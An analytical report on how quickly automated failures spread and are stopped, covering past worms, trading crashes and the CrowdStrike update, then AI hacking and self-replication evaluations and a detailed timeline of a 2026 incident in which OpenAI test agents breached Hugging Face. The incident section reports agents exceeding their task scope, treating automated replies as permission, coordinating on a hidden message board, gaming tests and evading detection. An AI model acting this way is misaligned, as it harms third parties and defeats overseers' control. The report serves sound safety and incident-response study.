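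The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved the most. Knight bore almost all of the loss and survived only because investors put in $400 million within days. A rival took it over the following year. The Flash Crash was much larger, but the exchanges could undo much more of it.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. This was enough to ground flights and disrupt hospitals, financial companies and government offices around the world, according to Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026). Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated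 the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike's withdrawal of the faulty update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. The software loaded whenever Windows started, so many machines crashed again before they could download a correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often by hand, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of affected systems were working again after six days and 99 percent after ten.

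The CrowdStrike failure was accidental, and customers had chosen to give the company's software deep access to their computers. CrowdStrike released changes to its main program in stages but sent this kind of update to everyone at once. If it had sent the update to 1 percent of customers first and waited an hour, perhaps 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages too.

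### What determined the damage

| Case | Time to spread or run | What stopped it | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Hours | Disconnection and software fixes | Days |
| Code Red | Under 14 hours | A date in its own code | Weeks, with a second outbreak |
| Slammer | About 10 minutes | Lack of new targets, then traffic filters | Up to a week at one bank |
| Flash Crash | Minutes | A five-second halt, for the futures | Prices within half an hour, trades that evening |
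| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Staff | Rescue within days, but most losses were permanent |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | Withdrawal of the update | About ten days |

Slammer spread the fastest of these failures, hundreds of times faster than Code Red, but it did less harm than NotPetya, a program released in June 2017. The difference in harm came mostly from the payload, the part of a malicious program that acts on a machine once it is inside. Restarting and patching a computer was enough to remove Slammer. NotPetya scrambled its victims' data and left no working way to recover it. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. Maersk, the shipping company, had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, which took ten days.

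Stopping the damage a worm does can matter more than stopping its spread. WannaCry, a worm that locked files and demanded payment, was built to do nothing further if a certain web address existed. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered that address within hours of the outbreak in May 2017. Hutchins writes in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that the worm reached between 3 and 16 million computers but locked only a couple of hundred thousand. It still spreads today but doesn't lock files.

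A failure also needs similar targets to spread. Slammer could infect only machines running particular Microsoft software, and the CrowdStrike update crashed only Windows machines. In CBS News's *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the internet's variety of equipment and operating systems is a defence because no single weakness is common to them all.

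Some weaknesses are very widespread, though. TheZvi's *The Hackening* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, researchers using AI found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Amazon reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw four days before its disclosure. Many sites went offline while their owners installed the fix.

Repairs can also cause disruption. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes outages at banks and the US National Security Agency in November 2026 to a rapid series of patches for security flaws that AI had discovered. Installing every patch at once may prevent an attack but cause a failure like CrowdStrike's, while testing patches for a month leaves an organisation exposed.

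The five-second halt worked because nobody had to authorise it. Most companies have nothing similar for their computer networks. MalwareTech cites CrowdStrike's finding that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold in a network to another machine or a more powerful account. The fastest took 27 seconds. Security staff may raise an alarm within seconds, but in many organisations other departments can then take days to review the incident and decide what to do.

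Hutchins thinks buying AI to sort alerts faster would not solve this. If defenders take 30 minutes to lock stolen accounts and isolate machines, an average attacker will outpace them however quickly the alert arrives. He recommends securing the network in advance so that a stolen password gives access to very little. He also notes that attackers were speeding up before ChatGPT existed, and sees little evidence that AI is the reason.

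### The comparison with the Morris worm

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, called the Morris worm "a good analogy for what might be about to happen" in cybersecurity. Their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how defenders overcame the attackers' early advantage without restricting access to computers or the internet. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems harder to attack, tested software automatically and got better at distributing patches. Narayanan and Kapoor think a similar effort could work against AI-driven attacks, but don't expect it to happen without investment and planning.

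Silicon Prairies takes a more optimistic view of the comparison, arguing that people should expect, and even welcome, incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The Morris worm was a domestic accident that did little lasting damage, and it prompted the US government to set up a computer emergency response team before anyone launched a malicious attack on that scale.

History supports the claim that society recovered, but it also shows that people learned slowly. One of the weaknesses Morris used was a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and lets an attacker overwrite its memory. Code Red exploited the same kind of flaw 13 years later, and Slammer did so after that. In both cases a patch was available, but tens of thousands of owners had not installed it. An analogy with 1988 is therefore not very reassuring if defenders need 15 years to learn from a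 warning.

Another objection is that the old worms were much simpler than AI agents. Slammer could not change its method when operators blocked its traffic, and WannaCry could not respond when Hutchins registered the address. Azhar argues that today's agents can search and combine what people know about networks and software, and can use something like discretion and deception over long periods. CleverHans Lab built an AI-driven worm in an isolated laboratory network. It looked for different weaknesses on each machine, so patching one flaw would not stop it. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit on AI security, told Fortune (2026) that this worm should be a wake-up call like the Morris worm.

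Earlier malware sometimes adapted, but only when people changed it. When researchers began to block the 250 web addresses a day that the Conficker worm used to receive instructions, its makers took weeks to respond with a 2009 version that generated 50,000 a day. An AI agent might make a similar change while defenders were still installing their first fix. It could also reach more kinds of machine, so the variety of machines that limited Slammer would offer less protection.

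Adapting slows a worm down. Hutchins notes that language models are among the slowest forms of automation, and that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". But a worm could be far slower than Slammer and still spread faster than most organisations could respond. If the number of infected machines doubled every hour, it would grow from one to about a million in 20 hours.

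A lack of computing power might prevent such growth. Slammer could run on any computer it infected, but most computers could not run a capable AI model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CBS News that agents would have to obtain advanced chips, which are scarce. A worm that relied on such a model could use a few powerful machines to attack many ordinary ones, but its growth would then depend on how many powerful machines it could capture. The owners of those machines would have a good chance of noticing the extra load.

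### Only the failures that society survived

No automated failure has killed everyone, but this is very weak evidence about how likely one was, because nobody would be left to record it. The absence of smaller disasters is better evidence. If fast software failures often killed thousands of people, many survivors could report them, yet four decades of worms and faulty updates have produced no known case on that scale.

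The record also leaves out many successes. Regulators wrote a long report on the Flash Crash, but they rarely write one about an order that a risk limit blocks before it reaches the market. The published cases therefore make automatic safeguards look less reliable than they are.

Some of the good outcomes depended on attackers' choices. Slammer infected most of its targets before anyone could intervene, so defenders could not have prevented much of the damage if its creator had added code to erase the infected computers' disks.

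## Controlled tests of what AI systems can do and how quickly

To spread like past computer worms but adapt to each target, an AI agent would need to carry out long tasks without help and break into networks. It would be harder to stop if it could also copy itself. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and have also tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work in biology. The tests reveal more about what a model can do than about how fast it does it, and people often mistake the most widely quoted figure for a measure of speed.

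### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on software and research tasks that took people anywhere from one second to 16 hours. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is:

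p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. If b were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have an 80 percent chance of completing a four-hour task.

A 16-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 16 hours. The model itself might take 20 minutes or two days. A later model with a 32-hour horizon could do longer tasks, but it might not do any single task faster.

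| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. The last value is only a lower bound. METR, which keeps the current figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. If a model completes almost every task in a test, the test can show that its horizon is long but not how long.

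The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January figures put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, later calculated from METR's data that the 80 percent horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow about threefold at the slowest of these rates, sevenfold at AISI's and seventeenfold at the fastest.

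The three-doubling warning period in the earlier example would last 21 months at the slowest rate and about nine months at the fastest. But a time horizon measures danger only indirectly. Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software or research, and METR warns in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI's abilities differ greatly across kinds of tasks.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

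AISI tests AI models' hacking skills on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model can attack without affecting anyone. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so an organisation that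 reassessed its risks only when a new model came out would have missed the change.

If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On a real network, however, the first failed attempts might alert the owner. The two ranges had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the models.

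AISI also has a larger set of short hacking tasks, from which it calculates time horizons like METR's but at 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a single jump or a faster trend.

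This uncertainty partly reflects a shortage of hard tasks. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI timed people on just over a third of the whole set and used expert estimates for the rest. The 4.7-month figure is fairly stable, since leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

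### How long the attacks took

A harder range, Zero Energy, gives direct measurements of elapsed time. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It is much better protected than The Last Ones, and AISI planted no weaknesses for a model to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

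On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

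These attacks were much slower than Slammer, which reached most of its targets within ten minutes, but they still finished sooner than many organisations could respond. At the median pace, GPT-6.2 Astra could start at 5 p.m. and finish before 8.30 the next morning, when many offices are still empty. GPT-6 Astra could start on Friday evening and finish before Sunday lunchtime. Either attack would end before the three-day response in the earlier example was complete.

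The timing did not include breaking in from outside, though. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. A real attacker would have to break in first, which could take minutes or weeks.

Zero Energy also had no security team to interrupt them. Its computers had automatic protection, but neither people nor AI responded to alerts. Fifteen hours would give a team that watches its network through the night a long time to intervene. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

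Faster chips would shorten the elapsed time for the same model, and so might several agents working on different parts of the network at once. The median fell by almost two thirds from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

AISI's figures also don't show how much faster the models were than a person. Its 20-hour human estimate is for The Last Ones, a much easier target than Zero Energy. To measure the difference, researchers would have to time people and models on the same network.

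In one example from outside security, reported in July 2026, AI took 11 days to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. The port came to 535,496 lines of code, or about 34 lines a minute, day and night. People could not read code that quickly, let alone check it, so they would have had to rely on automatic tests.

The Bun port is a single success, so it is weak evidence of how often such projects fail. The task was also well suited to AI. A port converts existing software, so the agents could compare the new version with the old one and correct mistakes immediately. Few harmful projects other than hacking have such a clear standard for checking the work.

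### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI tells models to attack in its cyber ranges, but it has also looked for attacks that it did not request. These are relevant to failures in which an agent exceeds its authority. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulated security tests in which GPT-6 Astra was supposed to stay within a defined set of targets. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

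Such an attack can spread as widely as the faulty CrowdStrike update did, because an attacker who alters the software once can reach everyone who installs it.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It got an automatic reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. A person reading the request could have refused, so a company could prevent some of these attacks by making its agents wait for a human answer. But waiting would remove much of the speed that makes agents useful, so companies have a reason to keep the automatic reply.

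AISI later rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. The model still carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, though only occasionally. Clearer instructions may therefore reduce such attacks but not reliably prevent them.

The 29.2 percent does not estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would do this in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and had drawn on past incidents to design situations in which a model might well misbehave. The model may also have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated. If so, it could have attacked more readily because it believed nothing real was at stake, or behaved better because it suspected a test.

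Such behaviour can occur even when the consequences are real. AISI had earlier found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs it conducted on the live internet. Comparing the three models is more informative than any single rate, because AISI tested them all in the same way. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often.

### Copying and surviving removal

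A failure is harder to contain if the AI can move to computers its operator does not control. In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, which splits this ability into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's parameters out, starting the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. Models' success rate on AISI's component tasks rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025.

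A model that can complete each stage of a task may still fail the whole task. If it had a 60 percent chance of passing each of four stages and only one try, it would get through all four about 13 percent of the time. Repeated tries would improve its chances, but one very hard stage could still stop it every time. The models that AISI tested in 2025 had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

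AISI saw early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. None of the models behaved harmfully or spontaneously in those tests.

The same copying ability can make an AI a nuisance or a persistent threat, depending on how fast people find and remove the copies. Suppose that each running copy makes a new one every two days. If defenders delete copies after one day on average, each copy leaves an average of half a successor and the population dies out. If copies last eight days on average, each leaves about four successors and the population grows quickly.

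A copy of an AI system is easiest to remove when it depends on a service that someone else runs, because a cloud company, for example, can close the account. Removal is harder if copies are spread across several countries.

Tests in 2026 mostly covered skills that would help an AI system to spread. AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench in March to test whether agents can break out of the isolated environments in which developers run them. CleverHans Lab built its AI-driven worm, and Zero Energy showed that models could take over a protected network. How long a system would last after spreading depends on people's efforts to delete it, and nobody was trying to do that in Zero Energy.

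### Why laboratory work is slower

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work in biology. The researchers divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

Those percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the true success rate. It is good evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about whether it did so for a small minority. This matters because one capable person may be enough to cause a disaster.

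A UK government summary of AISI's work from December 2025 is more worrying. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AI outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before. These findings and the less worrying ones could both be true, since AI might help someone with a particular procedure but not with a long series in which each procedure depends on the last. Knowledge tests also don't measure manual skill.

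The models in the trial dated from mid-2025. The 50 percent horizon measured by METR rose from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 that August to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview the following spring. That progress was in software, so it does not show how a new biology trial would turn out, but the old result is a poor basis for confidence about current models.

Physical work still limits the pace. Living material takes time to grow, so a mistake may not show for days. Someone also has to wait for supplies and handle them. Bench space limits how many experiments a laboratory can run at once, whereas a thousand copies of a model can each try an attack on software at the same time.

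Suppose a project has five stages, each lasting a week, and a failed stage has to start again. With a 50 percent chance of success at each stage, the project takes ten weeks on average. If AI advice raises the chance to 80 percent, the average falls to just over six weeks. Even with perfect advice, the project would take five weeks, because the advice reduces the number of failures without making each attempt faster.

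### From test results to real damage

AISI's ranges have no defenders, so they are probably easier to attack than real networks with good security. The simulated company in Zero Energy was also small, had no cloud services and ran software without the latest security updates. But Haigh noted that it might be better protected than many live networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK companies on their own.

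GPT-6 Astra's results on other targets were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model failed most of the security company's medium and hard challenges and all of those in the most difficult category. But the model also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. An attacker who has such a flaw can choose victims who use that software, and doesn't need to be able to break into every system.

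Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI limits its short hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so it can compare results across models. On the ranges, it has allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI describing its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

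Scores can also mislead because models cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for an attack it could not carry out elsewhere.

AISI removes safeguards to measure a model's full ability. The results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, but some users don't face those safeguards. A developer may run its own models internally without the public filters, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are freely available, can try to remove its safeguards. AISI found in July that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Based on similar figures, Haigh expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's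 hacking ability during 2027.

An attack can succeed in a test without reaching the point where it would cause harm. The Zero Energy test ended when the model recovered one administrator's secret. A criminal would still have to steal something valuable or shut down an important service, and the damage would depend on the victim. A hospital that had practised working from backups might lose a day, while one without backups could be cancelling operations for weeks.

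A more useful test for escalation would continue past the break-in and record when defenders first noticed the attack, when they stopped it and how long they took to restore the network. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which could show when defenders notice an attack and when they stop it.

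## Incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so its tests could not show how long people take to notice or stop an attack by AI agents. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 provides real figures for both. It arose from OpenAI's training and testing of new models, and OpenAI's technical report gives the times of many of the steps to the minute. All times below are in UTC.

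### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI ran its agents in isolated environments and let them fetch software packages from a shared internal server. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file for its task left a note on that server, asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, which turned the server into an unsanctioned message board.

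On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this activity at about the same time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

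The agents kept their access for just over eight days, until they overloaded the server and caused an outage late on 4 July. OpenAI first stepped in on 5 July, when its staff found signs of the break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The staff had a rebuilt server running within five and a half hours of opening a security incident. A warning counts as detection only if it leads someone to step in, so OpenAI took 54 days to detect the failure that began on 12 May.

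Even then, OpenAI's response mostly addressed the vulnerable server rather than the agents' cooperation. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight, agents were on the internet again, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

Deleting the messages did not remove the cause. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI had begun training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, while the message board was in use, and the model could benefit from what earlier agents had written. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication. Gruetzemacher's "threat neutralisation" step is meant to prevent such relapses.

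Faulty tests also contributed. ExploitGym, the hacking test involved, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### From a message board to Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that July's main message board began at 23:00 on July 8, when an agent asked for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

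The number of agents that had posted on the board rose from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes. Growth then slowed, and only 76 had posted after six hours. Unlike a worm, these agents did not have to copy themselves. OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and many of the new agents found the board. About 1,200 agents had used it by 13 July.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They held off submitting these answers because they expected a second check on how they had obtained them. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have had perfect scores almost at once. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

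Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), interprets the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly seeking information about how the test was scored. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the agents' records show that they recognised it was outside their task.

The agents got internal data out of a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Twenty-six minutes later, they had posted working credentials for the company's systems on the message board. They ran their first commands on its servers at 16:07, and in under 13 hours they went from having access to one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. That day, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 to over 90 percent.

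Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over almost 108 hours, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the IT company noze, lists 1,135 actions on 10 July, when the agents were looking for a way in, and 7,677 on 11 July, after they had found one.

Over the whole period, the agents averaged fewer than three recorded actions a minute, and just over five on the busiest day. Some actions may have left no record, but the agents were still far slower than Knight Capital's faulty software, which made more than four million trades in 45 minutes. The agents' advantage was that they tried many approaches at once, worked through the weekend and told each other what had succeeded. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that such agents increase how many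 paths an attacker can test and how quickly it can replace those that fail.

### What ended the attack

The attack began to fade before Hugging Face cut the agents off. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers less than ten hours earlier, so we cannot tell how much further the attack would have spread.

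Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after they first extracted data. Several of its security systems had produced signals during the attack, but according to noze, nobody had connected them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system for sorting security alerts eventually linked the signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This would have helped during the attack, which peaked on a Saturday.

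Earlier in the campaign, the attacker had rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path, according to *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off its own systems and had the cloud company Modal close the outside system that the agents were using as a base. The lockout worked. One agent mistook the loss of access for an overloaded service and decided to wait, while another told the board that its stolen credential was no longer valid. But this was a fairly easy test of containment, because the coordinators had been gone for more than a day.

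AI helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI had turned off the usual filters for the attacking agents to measure their full abilities, so the agents were not blocked in this way. A defender without a suitable model ready would have taken longer.

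### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. Some of the agents that day ran on a different model and used material left behind in the earlier attack to regain administrator access. This was the second time that OpenAI's agents had used something left over from an earlier failure.

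On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of its own breach. Willison notes that this is how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

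| Stage | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note between agents to OpenAI's first intervention | 12 May | 5 July | 54 days |
| Rebuilt server to renewed internet access | 6 July, 01:16 | 8 July, 00:06 | 47 hours |
| First message on the main board to 53 agents posting | 8 July, 23:00 | 9 July, 02:00 | 3 hours |
| Renewed internet access to first internal data from Hugging Face | 8 July, 00:06 | 11 July, 04:38 | About 3 days |
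| First command at Hugging Face to control of several clusters | 11 July, 16:07 | Early on 12 July | Under 13 hours |
| First internal data to last recorded action | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, 14:14 | 58 hours |
| Last recorded action to OpenAI's recognition | 13 July | 20 July | 7 days |
| Alert about OpenAI's own systems to first steps to stop the tests | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5½ hours |

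People had the most time to act in the early stages. The agents spent weeks passing notes and three days looking for a way into Hugging Face, then took less than 13 hours to gain control of much of the system. An organisation that waited for clear evidence of serious harm would start responding in the fastest stage.

Attribution took a week even though both companies cooperated and OpenAI tried to help the victim. A criminal group would not have asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, so attribution could take much longer after deliberate misuse.

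### Why the published dates differ

Accounts of the breach start on different dates. Hugging Face's first disclosure covers the weekend of 11 and 12 July, when the agents moved through its own systems. Its later timeline starts on 9 July, when the agents were still taking over the outside system that they used as a base. OpenAI's account goes back further, to the notes from May and a file that an agent wrote to the server on 20 April.

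Accounts also differ on when some individual steps happened. OpenAI dates the first message after the rebuild to 16:01 on 8 July, seven hours earlier than Wijk and colleagues do. The earlier time is probably that of a test entry, since Wijk and colleagues found that the agent that founded the main board had been experimenting with the server for about seven hours before it posted a message. Hugging Face puts the agents' first commands on the outside system at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI puts them at 08:30, possibly because the two companies worked from different records.

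The length of the failure depends heavily on the chosen starting point. When Hugging Face shut the agents out, 62 days had passed since the first note, 17 days since agents took control of OpenAI's server, and less than two and a half days since data left Hugging Face. The longest figure shows how much time OpenAI had to prevent the attack. The shortest is more useful to potential victims, who could not have seen anything earlier.

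OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first notes in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. METR also did not examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation. The figures for how quickly OpenAI noticed and responded therefore come from OpenAI alone.

Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Most were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The broad sequence of events is well supported because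 Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records agree on most of it, but the claims about the agents' goals are less certain.

### The damage

Hugging Face confirmed that the agents accessed five datasets containing solutions to hacking tests, according to noze. The agents also read an internal database but did not change it. Hugging Face found no harm to its customers' models or to the software it publishes. OpenAI reported that the agents also ran code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's internal network and messaging system. It said they also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal and misused an account at another, unnamed organisation.

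Both companies could repair most of this by rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, although nobody can take back copied data. The breach shows how quickly agents can gain access to a company's systems, but because the harm never became very large, it doesn't show how long it would take to turn that access into a disaster.

The agents could probably have done more harm if they had been trying to, but they were pursuing a test score, and most of what they took was related to it. They had permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code, and one of them opened a draft change to a private repository. Nobody merged it, and Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code. An attacker who wanted to harm Hugging Face's users might have used the weekend to tamper with software they download.

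### Other incidents

Two earlier campaigns were deliberate, unlike the Hugging Face breach, which no person intended. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group linked to China had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to run an espionage operation against about 30 targets. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, an online wiki entry, describes a second campaign, in which one person used two AI systems to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. The security company Gambit Security disclosed the campaign in late February 2026, after recovering material belonging to the attacker.

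The wiki is a weak source, but its account suggests one way misuse may differ from an agent's own excesses. A spy or thief usually benefits from staying unnoticed, so a campaign may last for weeks even if each step is fast. AI could still make the campaign more dangerous by letting one person do what used to take a team. The harm then depends less on how quickly the attacker gets in than on how long the victim takes to notice.

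Several other incidents with agents in 2026 took months to become public.

| Incident | Began | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Breaches during Google's tests | May | September | About 4 months |
| Incident involving a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme | 18 June | 10 September | 12 weeks |
| Hugging Face breach | 9 July | 16 July | 1 week |

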